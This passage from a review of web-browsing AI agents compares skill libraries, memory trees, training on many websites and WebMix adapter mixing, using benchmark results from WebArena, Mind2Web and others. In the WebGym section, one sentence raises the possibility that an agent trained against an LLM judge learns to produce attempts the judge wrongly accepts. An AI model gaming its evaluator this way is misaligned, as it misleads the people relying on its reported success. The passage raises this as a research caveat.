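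On the 234 classified-ads tasks of VisualWebArena, these tools raised GPT-5-mini's success from 57.5% to 61.5%, a gain of about nine tasks, and cut the average number of steps from 8.9 to 6.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 2.7 points and GPT-4.1 gained 1.5. Each gain alone could be luck, but all three go the same way. Tools that the researchers demonstrated by hand brought GPT-5-mini to 66.0%, so automatic discovery still missed something. (WALT's headline score of 64.1% also includes a better page reader and an outside check of the result.)

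WALT builds its tools separately for each site, and Prabhu and colleagues don't test them on other sites. A search tool that relies on one site's URL format would fail on another. It can also stop working on its own site after a redesign, the problem that *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) examines.

*SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well an agent could use skills learned on one live website to complete tasks on another, across all 30 ordered pairs of six sites. The agent completed an average of 16.6% of tasks with SkillWeaver's skills and 35.9% with SCAFFOLD's. SkillWeaver's functions identify page elements by selectors, which are code names that don't exist on the second site. SCAFFOLD's skills instead contain descriptions such as "the search input", and a small vision model finds the matching element when the skill runs. SCAFFOLD also creates a skill only if at least two successful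 attempts support it, which keeps out details specific to a single task.

The comparison overstates the value of better skills, because SCAFFOLD also fine-tunes the agent's weights on its successful attempts. On a separate set of new sites, the full system scored 43.5%, SCAFFOLD without fine-tuning 34.0%, and SkillWeaver 25.8%. About half of the lead over SkillWeaver came from fine-tuning. The similarity between sites also matters. After learning on GitHub, whose pages work quite differently from a shop's, the agent completed only 27% to 31% of tasks on other sites.

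### Running a skill or reading it

An agent can't see the steps inside a skill stored as a program, so if the skill fails halfway, the agent can't tell what went wrong. *WEBXSKILL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each skill's script with a one-sentence explanation of every step. The agent can run the skill in one call, or read the explanations and carry out the steps itself. If the sort menu on a new site has a different name, an agent following the explanations can look for it.

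A language model creates the skills by picking out reusable sequences from trajectories that other agents produced on invented tasks. WebXSkill then runs each skill in a test environment and discards those that fail. GPT-5 completed 59.7% of WebArena tasks with no skills and 55.2% with unchecked skills. With checked skills, it completed 69.5% when it ran them and 68.8% when it read them. Weaker models tended to do better by reading skills. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 84.9% on WebVoyager when it read them and 71.9% when it ran them.

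Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested SkillWeaver and WALT on these 154 WebArena tasks. In its own software, SkillWeaver completed 37.4% of the tasks with GPT-5. When the researchers moved its skills into WebXSkill's software, the agent completed 59.7%, the same as it did there without any skills. With WALT's tools moved in the same way, it completed 62.3%. Most of the two systems' apparent weakness therefore came from their software, but their skills added little or nothing to a good agent, even on the sites they were made for.

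The transfer test used only skills from WebArena's five simulated sites. GPT-5 read them while working on 11 live WebVoyager sites and the more than 100 live sites in Online-Mind2Web. Neither baseline had skills. One used the same model and browser, and the other, stronger baseline could choose up to three actions at a time. Three models judged the Online-Mind2Web results. The table shows success rates in percent.

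| GPT-5 with | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web, GPT-4.1 as judge | Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5.1 as judge | Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 71.9 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| No skills, up to three actions at a time | 74.4 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 68.7 |
| Skills from the target sites, run | 86.1 | 68.7 | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| Skills from the target sites, read | 82.7 | 67.3 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Skills from WebArena only, read | 85.1 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 68.0 |

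On WebVoyager, the WebArena skills raised success from 71.9% to 85.1%, compared with 74.4% for the stronger baseline. With more than 400 tasks, a gap of over ten points is unlikely to be due to chance. The results on Online-Mind2Web are less clear. The agent with WebArena skills beat the stronger baseline by 7 to 9 points under two judges, but it was credited with two fewer tasks than that baseline under WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues had checked against human verdicts.

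Most surprisingly, the last two rows show that when the agent read its skills, those from five unrelated simulated sites worked about as well as those from the target sites. In that case, the benefit can't come mainly from knowing a particular site. It may come from general procedure, such as narrowing a list before reading it. The gains by site fit this explanation, because they weren't largest where WebArena has a close counterpart. Success on GitHub, which resembles WebArena's GitLab, rose by only 2.4 points from an already high 85.4%, while success on the sports site ESPN rose from 59.1% to 93.2%.

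If general procedure is what helps, a page of browsing advice written by a language model might work as well as stored experience. Wang, Wu and colleagues didn't test such a page as a control, so the 85.1% shows that these texts help on new sites, but not that they help because an agent once did the tasks.

### Dropping the old site's element names

Reading past trajectories and running saved skills both fail if the agent relies on details specific to the old site. In *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree*, Tan, Gao and Wu (2026) store each successful attempt at three levels so that the agent can reuse the plan without those details.

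- The intent level holds the goal in a standard form. "I want to fly to New York" becomes "Book a flight", with New York as a constraint.
- The stage level divides the task into parts such as "Filter Results". Each part has a condition that must hold before it starts ("Search results visible") and one that shows it is finished ("Price filter applied").
- The action level describes what to click by its role, label and position. It contains "the search button", for example, and never the old site's code for that button.

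A planner picks the stage that fits the current page, and an actor then looks for an element that matches the stored description. To rank a stage $g$, the system combines its similarity to the task and recent actions with the overlap between its conditions and the page:

$$\text{Score}(g) = 0.7 \times \text{similarity}(g) + 0.3 \times \text{overlap}(g)$$

Suppose the agent is looking at a list of flights. A stored checkout stage has a similarity of 0.8 but no overlap with the page, so it scores 0.56. A browsing stage with a similarity of 0.7 and an overlap of 0.5 scores 0.64, so it ranks higher. In one real case on TripAdvisor, an agent whose memory had no stages retrieved the instruction to click "Place Order" from an old Expedia checkout before it had chosen a flight. If no stage is a confident match, the agent widens its search, and if that fails, it works without memory.

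Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Mind2Web websites that did not appear in the stored attempts. The table also shows results on WebArena, where the agent builds its memory while working on the same sites.

| Memory | Correct steps on new Mind2Web sites (%) | Completed WebArena tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory tree | 39.7 | 38.7 |
| No conditions for stages | 37.1 | 36.2 |
| No separate planner | 35.8 | 33.5 |
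| No levels, only a list of steps | 33.2 | 32.1 |
| Old element names in place of descriptions | 12.4 | 34.5 |

The last row is the best evidence in this literature for why old trajectories mislead agents. Keeping the old names lowered scores by about 4 points on sites the agent already knew and 27 points on new ones. MindAct, which has no memory, got 30.1% of steps right on the new sites, so a memory full of old names is much worse than no memory.

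The tree's advantage over Agent Workflow Memory is smaller, with 39.7% of steps correct on new sites against about 34%. On new domains the gap is only 1.6 points (37.1% against 35.5%). The agent using the tree got every step right in only 3.2% of tasks on new sites, compared with about 2% for the other methods. Mind2Web's strict marking keeps all these scores low, but they are still far from showing that the agent can use a new site reliably.

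General descriptions also cause errors. A description must be general enough to fit another site but precise enough to identify one button. An agent trying to load more posts on a social media page looked for a button containing the word "more" and clicked "Show more replies" instead of "Load more posts". On another page, a click correctly opened a pop-up, but the stored condition required a new address, so the agent kept repeating the click.

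### Matching pages by layout

An agent may also fail to use a helpful routine because it doesn't recognize where the routine applies. Most systems look for skills whose descriptions resemble the task. They can therefore miss the similarity between submitting a forum post and reviewing a product in a shop, which sound different but both involve filling in a short field and a long one and pressing a button. *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillMigrator, which finds such matches by comparing the structure of the pages.

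Each of its skills has a one-sentence purpose, a template such as "fill in the fields and submit", a list of fields with synonyms, and an outline of the page where the skill worked. For every subtask, SkillMigrator gives each stored skill $k$ a score:

$$\text{score}(k) = 0.6 \times \text{text similarity} + 0.4 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{edits}}{\text{size of the larger outline}}\right)$$

The number of edits is the number of changes needed to turn one page outline into the other. If the outlines have 10 and 12 elements and differ by 6 edits, their layout similarity is 0.5. With a text similarity of 0.3, the total score is 0.38. SkillMigrator uses the best skill if its score is at least 0.20 and otherwise lets the model act step by step.

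It then matches fields by meaning. In the printed example, a skill for posting to a forum fills in a shop's review form. The synonym list for a post's title includes "Summary", so the title goes into the "Summary" field and the body goes into "Review". The program types and clicks without further calls to the language model.

Without the layout comparison, success on WebArena fell from 45.7% to 39.2%, close to the 38.5% that the same model, GPT-4.1, achieved with no skills. However, SkillMigrator's main benefit is fewer model calls rather than more completed tasks. It needed 5.4 model-chosen actions per successful WebArena task, compared with 6.5 without skills.

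He, Cui and colleagues also tested it on new Mind2Web sites and domains, along with ASI and PolySkill. ASI turns an agent's successful attempts into functions. PolySkill gives each skill one shared definition, such as "search for a product", and a separate implementation for every site. A GPT-4.1 judge decided whether each task succeeded, so the scores are much higher than under Mind2Web's usual rule of matching every recorded step. The table shows success rates in percent.

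| Skills | New sites | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| ASI, fixed before the test | 54.9 | 57.3 |
| PolySkill, fixed before the test | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| SkillMigrator, fixed before the test | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| ASI, adding skills during the test | 58.7 | 62.1 |
| PolySkill, adding skills during the test | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| SkillMigrator, adding skills during the test | 60.5 | 63.0 |

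On new sites in a familiar domain, skills from elsewhere raised or lowered the agent's success rate by no more than 1.4 points. On new domains, all three fixed skill libraries lowered it. Letting the agent add skills during the test raised success by 3 to 5 points in every case, but the agent was then learning from the sites on which it was tested. On new domains, this only brought its success rate back to about what it had been with no skills.

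These results look much less favorable than WebXSkill's gain of 13 points with WebArena skills. The two tests differ in the sites, the model, the judge and how the agent uses a skill. SkillMigrator runs its skills, while GPT-5 read WebXSkill's as instructions and could ignore a step that didn't fit the page. Testing the same borrowed skills in both modes on the same new sites would show how much being able to ignore steps helps, but neither group did this.

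## How well do agents work on websites absent from their training?

GPT-5 did better on unfamiliar live sites after reading skills written for five unrelated sites. Training on many websites might carry over in the same way, so a developer could then use the trained model on other sites with no memory and no exploration. The owner of the shop with the Magento admin panel would not need to prepare anything.

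### The drop on Mind2Web

Deng and colleagues designed Mind2Web to measure how well training carries over to new tasks, websites and domains. They trained agents on 1,009 tasks from 73 websites and tested them on three other sets. The first has 252 new tasks on the training websites, the second has 177 tasks on new websites in domains seen in training, and the third has 912 tasks in two broad domains, Information and Service, that they left out of training.

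MindAct, the agent built by Deng and colleagues, chooses a page element in two stages. A small model ranks all the elements, and a larger one then answers multiple-choice questions about the top 50. With a fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL as the larger model, the agent got 52.0% of steps right on familiar sites, 38.9% on new sites and 39.6% in new domains. The ranking was only slightly less accurate on new sites, placing the right element in the top 50 in 85.3% of cases, compared with 88.9% on familiar ones. Most of the loss must therefore have come from choosing among the candidates. Since new domains were no harder than new sites, Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty came from differences in page design rather than subject.

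The 13-point drop probably overstates the value of training on a site. Verma and colleagues found that many of the "new" tasks on familiar sites closely resemble tasks in the training set, which could inflate the 52.0%. The new sites may also have been partly just harder, since GPT-4, which had no fine-tuning on any of these sites, scored 30.1% on the new ones and 36.2% on the familiar ones, though it attempted only 50 tasks from each set. The drop disappears for whole tasks, where the fine-tuned agent completed about 5% on both familiar sites (13 of 252) and new ones (9 of 177). Agents in 2023 completed so few tasks on any site that completion rates could hardly show the benefit of a familiar one.

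### Practicing single skills on invented websites

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) study what a small model should practice to work on sites it has never seen. They built MiniWeb, a set of 65 synthetic websites based on 37 basic interactions, such as setting a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell. People wrote 369 tasks that chain these interactions. In one, the agent must search a map site for coffee, set the minimum rating to four stars and open a particular café. One agent opened the right café without setting the rating filter, and MiniWeb's checks can identify the filter step as the one that failed.

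Small errors add up quickly over a chain. Ten open models that Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested without further training completed 62% of tasks with a single interaction. Their success on tasks with $n$ interactions was close to

$$0.62^{\,n}$$

which is 24% for three. If practice raised the success rate for each interaction to 80%, the figure for three would be 51%.

Some of these errors have nothing to do with how well the agent knows the site. Dragging was the weakest skill for every model, with an average success rate of 12.4%. In 72% of the failures, the agent reached the right slider or drawing area but got the movement or the step right after it wrong.

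Pham-Dinh and colleagues generated training data from 52 of the sites and kept 13 for testing. A crawler finds the controls on a training site and records the request that each one sends to the server. A language model then writes an instruction for one control, and a coding model writes a short script that carries it out with mouse and keyboard. The system keeps the attempt only if a check of the site's state fails at the start and passes at the end, so an attempt that does nothing can't count as a success. This produced 3,128 trajectories at about four cents each. The researchers added versions that chain two interactions or include a corrected mistake, then trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the combined data.

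On 103 single-interaction tasks from the 13 new sites, the model's success rate rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. But it did no better on the full tasks and much worse on other benchmarks. It had practiced one interaction at a time, so it tended to stop after one interaction.

One solution was to put a planner in front of the executor. The planner is Qwen3.5-4B with no extra training. At each turn, it reads the current page, gives the executor a short instruction and waits for a report. The executor is the same model with an adapter switched on, and it can take up to 15 actions per instruction.

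| Qwen3.5-4B set-up (success, %) | New MiniWeb sites | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 38.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 | 17.9 |
| One agent, trained on single skills | 39.2 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 8.6 |
| Planner with untrained executor | 45.2 | 30.7 | 59.9 | 21.8 |
| Planner with executor trained on whole tasks | 47.8 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 23.2 |
| Planner with executor trained on single skills | 58.1 | 36.4 | 65.5 | 33.9 |

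The full system beat the untrained agent by 9 to 20 points on every benchmark, but only part of that gain came from training. On WebVoyager, the planner alone added 14.4 points and training the executor added 5.6. On Online-Mind2Web, the planner added 3.9 points and training added 12.1. Since neither model had trained on the benchmarks' trajectories, the gains from training are good evidence that training on some sites improves performance on others.

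In Plan-and-Act, by contrast, adding an untrained planner cut a trained executor's success rate by more than half. That planner wrote the whole plan before seeing any results, while this one sees the page before each instruction. The executor had also been trained on short instructions of this kind, which probably matters as much.

That second difference complicates the comparison between skills and whole tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues also trained an executor on the same number of whole-task trajectories from the same 52 sites. The executor trained on single skills did better on all four tests, by 10.7 points on Online-Mind2Web and 10.2 on the new MiniWeb sites, though of these two gaps only the first remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the planner assigns single skills, which the executor trained on whole tasks had not been trained to carry out separately.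 The result is therefore better evidence for training an executor on the kind of work it will be given than for training on skills instead of whole tasks. A fairer comparison would use an agent trained on whole tasks and run without a planner.

The scores are also still low. The best version fails two thirds of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web. With general training, it reaches 36.4% on WebArena-Lite, below the 53.33% reached by the Llama-3.1-8B that Erdogan and colleagues trained specifically for those sites, though the models and the amount of training also differ.

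### Does a wider range of sites help?

MiniWeb has 52 training sites, while *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) assembles 292,092 tasks on 127,645 live websites. It holds out 1,167 tasks for testing, each from a different website, and removes every training task on those sites.

A simple form of reinforcement learning raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that works from screenshots, from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites absent from its training. During training, a GPT-4o judge checked each attempt against a list of criteria, and the agent learned only from the attempts it judged successful. The test included more than a thousand tasks, so a gain of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

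The reported scores may be slightly inflated. They are the peaks of curves measured on the test set, which favors points in training where the agent scored well by chance. The same kind of judge also supplied the training reward, so the agent could have learned to produce attempts that the judge wrongly accepts. Bai and colleagues compared the judge with people on 80 attempts, which is a small sample for ruling this out.

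To test whether variety matters, another run used the same training method with a random half of the 24 subject categories removed. The agent peaked at 31.0%, compared with 34.5% with every category. Both runs used about 36,000 attempts, and around 150,000 tasks remained after the cut, so the smaller set didn't force the agent to repeat tasks. The gain over the untrained model was 4.8 points with half the categories and 8.3 with all of them. That 3.5-point difference is a bit under twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent, so it suggests that variety helps but isn't conclusive.

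An agent trained only on easy tasks, which are spread over many more websites, scored 36.9% and beat one trained on a mix weighted toward harder tasks. Bai and colleagues think the agent trained on the harder mix overfitted because it saw the same narrow set of sites repeatedly. An agent trained on tasks sampled evenly from the whole collection did best, at 38.2%.

Bai and colleagues achieved the last gain, from 38.2% to 42.9%, by cutting the maximum length of a training attempt by a third, so that the agent learned from direct solutions rather than long ones with lucky recoveries. They also excluded steps that left the screen unchanged. The untrained model often got stuck repeating a click that did nothing, and this happened much less after training. Much of what an agent needs on a new site seems to be the ability to act directly and avoid repeating failed actions, which isn't specific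 to any website.

Bai and colleagues compare their 42.9% with 27.1% for GPT-4o and 29.8% for GPT-5, which attempted 300 of the tasks. The comparison is poor evidence of GPT-5's ability, because a weak harness probably held it back. They gave GPT-5 the prompt they used for Qwen. With WebChallenger's more careful software, GPT-5 reached 68.7% on WebArena-Lite, although the tasks there are different.

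### Are six sites enough?

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on only the six WebArena sites, including WebArena's copy of Wikipedia, and substantially improved its performance on new sites. Gemini 3 Pro generated users and tasks for the six sites, attempted 3,000 tasks, and judged the results using notes on what a correct outcome should look like. Qwen3.5-9B then learned to imitate the 2,322 attempts that passed.

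They then tested it in the same harness on five benchmarks. WorkArena and its harder successor, WorkArena++, use ServiceNow, a commercial platform for office work such as ordering equipment and filing records. ServiceNow looks nothing like the training sites. VisualWebArena is only partly new, because it reuses WebArena's shop and forum.

| Benchmark (success, %) | Qwen3.5-9B | After training | Untrained Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3 Pro |
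|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (training sites) | 31.0 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 51.2 |
| VisualWebArena | 28.5 | 33.9 | 37.4 | 49.0 |
| WorkArena, level 1 | 33.3 | 51.5 | 57.0 | 79.7 |
| WorkArena++, level 2 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 18.9 | 41.6 |
| MiniWoB | 63.2 | 69.0 | 70.9 | 74.7 |

The student gained 18.2 points on ServiceNow, more than the 10.5 it gained on the sites it was trained on. Lù and Reddy argue that it learned general skills, such as filling in forms and reading tables, and that six sites are enough to cover them.

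Comparing 18.2 with 10.5 is a little misleading because there was more to gain on ServiceNow. Training closed 52% of the gap between student and teacher on WebArena, 39% on WorkArena and 19% on WorkArena++. By that measure, the student did learn something specific to its training sites. Its success rate rose by 18.0 points in WebArena's admin panel. In one task there, the untrained model spent ten actions on filters and returned the wrong order, while the trained model clicked the right order on the dashboard and answered in two actions.

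Learning to reason step by step may explain much of the rest. When Lù and Reddy removed the teacher's written reasoning from the training data, the student reached only 33.6% on WebArena, 2.6 points above its starting score. They tried this only on WebArena, but a habit of reasoning before each action should carry over to any site. Familiarity with the harness should also carry over, since all five tests used the same one.

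The results from six sites and from 127,645 sites don't really conflict. Lù and Reddy didn't vary the number of sites, and Bai and colleagues didn't test a handful of sites with a strong teacher. A small model can evidently learn a good deal from a few sites, and the WebGym results suggest that more variety then adds a few points.

The table also shows that performance depends heavily on the base model. Qwen3.5-27B, with no training on this data, matched the trained 9B model on WebArena and beat it on every other benchmark. It completed almost twice as many of the long tasks in WorkArena++. Someone who can run the larger model will get better results on a new site by using it than by training the smaller one this way.

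### The strongest general models

In that table, Gemini 3 Pro ran in a plain harness with no site memory. It completed 79.7% of the basic ServiceNow tasks and 41.6% of the harder ones. Stronger models have been released since.

Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80% on 100 tasks on live websites, 12 points ahead of GPT-5.5. The tasks include filling in forms, searching, handling downloaded files and combining information from several pages. Browser Use made both the benchmark and the open-source browsing software that ran the test, so the scores can't be compared with those on WebVoyager or Online-Mind2Web. Still, this general model's success rate is far higher than those of the small trained agents on their own tasks.

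Laboratories mostly report results on related skills. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 91.5% on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, against 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. On an offline version of OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, Astra scores 72.6%, including partial credit, against 70.2% for Opus 5. For Mind2Web, the page reports only speed. Astra finishes the tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous setup, partly because of new software around the model. None of these results measures how often the model completes a task in an unfamiliar back-office system.

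Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark outside the web, may be more relevant. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out how new interactive environments behave. Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. If that ability extends to websites, such a model could learn what "Show Report" does by clicking it once during the task, which would make advance exploration less useful. But an agent can't experiment as freely in a shop with real orders as it can in a puzzle.

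Newer versions have followed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes better reasoning and vision, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes better computer use.

It is unclear whether site memory still helps models as strong as Fable 5 and Astra. The best evidence comes from older models and is mixed. Written rules about WebArena's sites raised GPT-4.1's success rate by less than one percentage point, while WebXSkill's checked skills raised GPT-5's by almost ten. If those skills helped GPT-5 mainly by supplying good general procedure, newer models may already follow it, so the gains measured with GPT-5 may not apply to them.

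If an agent already completes 80% of its tasks, memory can raise its success rate by at most 20 percentage points. That gain can come only from tasks it fails because it lacks information about the site, so memory won't fix misread instructions. As models improve, memory is most likely to stay useful for facts specific to one company, such as which of two similar order reports its accountants use, because a stronger model can't infer them. Public benchmarks contain few such facts. Memory could also save steps on tasks the agent would have completed anyway.

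### What "unseen" means

All these results depend on the test sites being new to the agent. Fine-tuning data is easy to check for these sites, but the model was also pretrained on much of the web, which may have included them.

Neither WebArena nor ServiceNow is a good stand-in for a tool that a company built for its own use. The problem is clearest with WebArena, which uses well-known software such as GitLab. Lù and Reddy's student model had not been trained to act on ServiceNow, but ServiceNow is a widely used product, and Qwen's training data may well include its public documentation.

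MiniWeb comes closer, since its sites didn't exist until Pham-Dinh and colleagues had a coding agent build them. Without further training, Qwen3.5-4B completed 40.1% of all MiniWeb tasks, between its scores on WebArena-Lite and WebVoyager, though the tasks differ too much in difficulty for a precise comparison. The model evidently doesn't need to have read about a site to use it. However, an invented map site works much like a real one, and the same builders made the training and test sites. The gain on Online-Mind2Web's live sites is therefore better evidence of transfer.

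Researchers could measure prior exposure by renaming the menus and rearranging the pages of a familiar program such as GitLab, then running the same tasks again. A model that relied on its training data about the program should do worse, much as an agent with a stored map does after a site is redesigned.

Benchmarks can also leak into training sets. Bai and colleagues decided against holding out whole benchmarks because many share websites and types of task. Almost 128,500 of the tasks they collected come from only 13 sites, in a set built around WebVoyager, and they also used tasks from Online-Mind2Web. An agent trained on this collection could score high on WebVoyager, but it would be a specialist on that benchmark's sites, however many others it had practiced on. They avoided this problem by splitting training and test data by website.

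Pham-Dinh and colleagues' agent had a milder advantage. They didn't train it on trajectories from other benchmarks, but they chose many of the 37 interactions by sorting through 15,700 tasks from WebArena, WebVoyager, Mind2Web and a shopping benchmark. The agent had therefore practiced what those tests tend to ask for, although it had never visited the test sites. Outsiders can't check even this much for commercial models, because they don't know which websites a laboratory used for training.

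Live websites are more varied than copies, but some block agents. Bai and colleagues kept a running list of sites that refused access and avoided them during training. Pham-Dinh and colleagues excluded from their tests any tasks that were impossible or that their own network blocked, which left 536 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks and 280 of Online-Mind2Web's 300. Their scores therefore aren't strictly comparable with scores on the full sets.

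Scoring is also harder on live sites, since researchers can't check the server to see whether an order went through. Even on MiniWeb, where the server logs every request, a human audit of 120 attempts found that checks of the log were right 88.9% of the time. A language model that saw both the log and the screenshots was right 92.2% of the time.

Saved copies of real sites are a possible compromise. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) record the traffic between a browser and a website and replay it later. Many of the page controls still work, and every agent can get the same version of a page even if the live site has since changed. They combine these copies with sites generated by a language model and use thousands of them to train an 8-billion-parameter agent. The agent outperforms open models of similar size on several benchmarks.

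## With the same model, does context achieve what training achieves?

Training on many websites helps an agent use one it has never seen. But a company that wants an agent for its own admin panel usually has some information about that panel, such as a manual, a few recorded tasks or notes from exploring it. The company can put this material in the agent's prompt or train the model on it.

Published scores seldom show whether context or training works better. WebATLAS completed nine more tasks than Plan-and-Act, for example, but the two agents used different models. A fair test keeps the model, harness and tasks the same. Ideally, it also gives both agents the same information, since one may otherwise get three examples in a prompt while the other is trained on three thousand.

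Such a test needs three scores: the model's success rate without adaptation, its rate with the adaptation, and its rate as a specialist on the target site. The share of the gap closed is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{adapted} - \text{unadapted}}{\text{specialist} - \text{unadapted}}$$

If a model completes 20% of tasks alone, 30% with examples in its prompt and 40% after site-specific fine-tuning, the examples close half of the gap. A negative share of the gap means that the adaptation lowered the success rate, and a share above 100% means that it beat fine-tuning. The share is unreliable when fine-tuning adds little. If fine-tuning raised the success rate only to 22%, one more task completed in a hundred would count as half of the gap.

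### Building an adapter from other sites' adapters

*Don't Retrain, Remix* (Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino, 2026) tests two small open models, Qwen-3.5 4B and Llama-3.1 8B. It compares examples in the prompt with several kinds of training and with its own method, WebMix, which assembles an adapter for a new site from adapters for other sites.

WebMix starts with a bank of LoRA adapters, one for each site that has demonstrations. If the new site is the shop's admin panel, the bank holds adapters for the shop, the forum, GitLab and the map. Each adapter learns to imitate its own site's demonstrations. A penalty limits how much each adapter changes the model's behavior on the other sites, so that the adapters interfere less when WebMix combines them. Without this penalty, the average success rate on new sites fell by more than seven points.

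The unadapted model then attempts one task on the new site while a program records the pages it visits. Another language model uses this record to write a manual with seven sections, covering the site's purpose and main menus, search, page layout, lists, forms, pitfalls and visual style. A program adds an eighth section with the task and a list of actions.

An encoder turns the manual into a list of 1,024 numbers. The router, a small neural network, reads these numbers and gives each adapter in the bank a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The new adapter is the weighted sum

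$$\Delta W = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\,\Delta W_k$$

where $\Delta W_k$ is the change that adapter $k$ makes to the model and $c_k$ is its weight. For the admin panel, the router might give 0.5 to the shop's adapter, 0.3 to GitLab's and 0.1 each to the other two. WebMix adds the result to the frozen model, and the agent can start work without any training on the new site.

The sum needs some care because each $\Delta W_k$ is a product of two matrices, $B_kA_k$. Averaging the matrices separately gives the wrong result. With two adapters at half weight each,

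$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}B_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}B_2\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}A_2\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right)$$

so each adapter would count for a quarter instead of a half, and the other terms would combine matrices that had never trained together. WebMix stacks the matrices in a way that gives the intended sum exactly.

The router learns from the sites in the bank. Given one site's manual, it learns to choose weights that make the combined adapter imitate that site's demonstrations well. Each site has only one manual, so the router learns from four manuals in the WebArena tests and apparently from two in another benchmark with three kinds of site. Having so few manuals is a good reason to predict a few weights instead of a whole adapter. When Ishmam and colleagues trained a network to generate the whole adapter, the agent completed 16.3% or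 25.4% of tasks on new sites, depending on the training method, compared with 22.9% for the unadapted model and 33.8% for WebMix.

### How much of the gap each method closed

The main test uses WebArena-Lite-v2. The table shows success rates and the share of the gap that each method closed, both in percent.

| What the model gets | Qwen-3.5 4B, success | Qwen-3.5 4B, share | Llama-3.1 8B, success | Llama-3.1 8B, share |
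|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.86 | 0 | 6.28 | 0 |
| Examples from other sites | 24.89 | 20 | 4.98 | −8 |
| Examples including the target site | 28.79 | 45 | 7.14 | 5 |
| Ordinary LoRA training on other sites | 29.22 | 48 | 12.12 | 36 |
| WebMix | 34.42 | 82 | 16.67 | 65 |
| Specialist | 37.23 | 100 | 22.29 | 100 |

Putting examples in the prompt was much less effective than training. Qwen closed less than half of the gap even when the examples included the target site. Llama barely benefited from those examples, and it did slightly worse with examples from other sites than with none.

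WebMix did much better, but it also relies on training, on sites other than the target. Ordinary LoRA training on those sites raised Qwen's success rate by 7.4 points, more than half of WebMix's 12.6-point gain. The rest comes from the way WebMix trains and combines its adapters. WebMix's result is therefore encouraging for a company that already has trained adapters for several sites, but not for one that has only a prompt.

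The share of the gap that WebMix closed, 82% overall, also varies a lot by site. With Qwen, WebMix matched the specialist on GitLab and beat it on the map. It closed 91% of the gap in the shop, 62% in the admin panel and 47% on the forum. These figures rest on few tasks. The percentages are consistent with 154 tasks, each attempted three times. WebMix's overall share would be 70% if the specialist had completed four more of those tasks, and 98% if it had completed four fewer.

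The share of Llama's gap that WebMix closed is uncertain for another reason. Ishmam and colleagues write that every method without data from the target site scored zero on the map site with Llama, but their table gives WebMix 7.69% there. If the zero is correct, WebMix closed 57% of the gap rather than 65%.

They also tested WebMix on *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that shows a wiki, a news site and a shop in the styles of six eras of web design. On new sites, WebMix's average equaled the specialist's with both models, at 33.75% for Qwen and 15.83% for Llama. This match probably overstates how well the method works, because Ishmam and colleagues chose some of its settings by their results on these same sites. For instance, they let the scout attempt one task because that gave Qwen the best average. With three tasks the success rate was 30.4%, and with five it was 30.8%, which would close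 about 70% of the gap to the specialist. It's odd that the agent did worse with more scouting, but with 80 test tasks the differences could be mostly chance.

The specialist, which learns only from the target site's demonstrations, isn't an upper limit either. When the bank and the router's training data also included the target site, WebMix reached 42.4% on WebArena-Lite-v2 with Qwen, five points above the specialist. *TimeWarp* also reports that LoRA did significantly worse than full fine-tuning with an earlier model, Qwen-3 4B. If the same holds here, a fully fine-tuned specialist would score higher, and every method in the table would close a smaller share of the gap.

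### What the scout reads

Ishmam and colleagues say that WebMix uses no demonstrations from the new site, but the model that writes the manual also receives the reference procedure for the scout's task, with the final answer removed. The task comes from the target site's training set. For the order-count task, such a procedure would list every step but leave out the counts. On a real site, someone would have to write the procedure.

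Access to solved tasks from the target site probably doesn't explain much of WebMix's lead over prompting, since the agent given examples from that site had them too and did worse. WebMix also uses the manual only to set the adapters' weights, and its agent never reads it. The encoder takes in at most 512 tokens, so the end of a long manual may have no effect. A sentence such as "order reports are under Reports" can shift the mixture of adapters, but the agent can't use it to work out where to click.

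The obvious next test is to put the same manual in the agent's prompt, which Ishmam and colleagues do not report doing. Their prompting results therefore apply only to examples, and a manual might do better or worse. It would also be useful to test the manual with an agent that already has a WebMix adapter, because the adapter could supply general habits while the manual supplied facts about the site.

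It's also unclear how much the scouting visit helps. In the TimeWarp tests, a version of WebMix without the scout's manual completed 29.2% of tasks, 4.6 percentage points less than the full system. Ishmam and colleagues didn't test the simplest alternative, giving every adapter the same weight. If that worked about as well, nobody would need to scout the site or write a procedure for it.

### The same data as examples and as training

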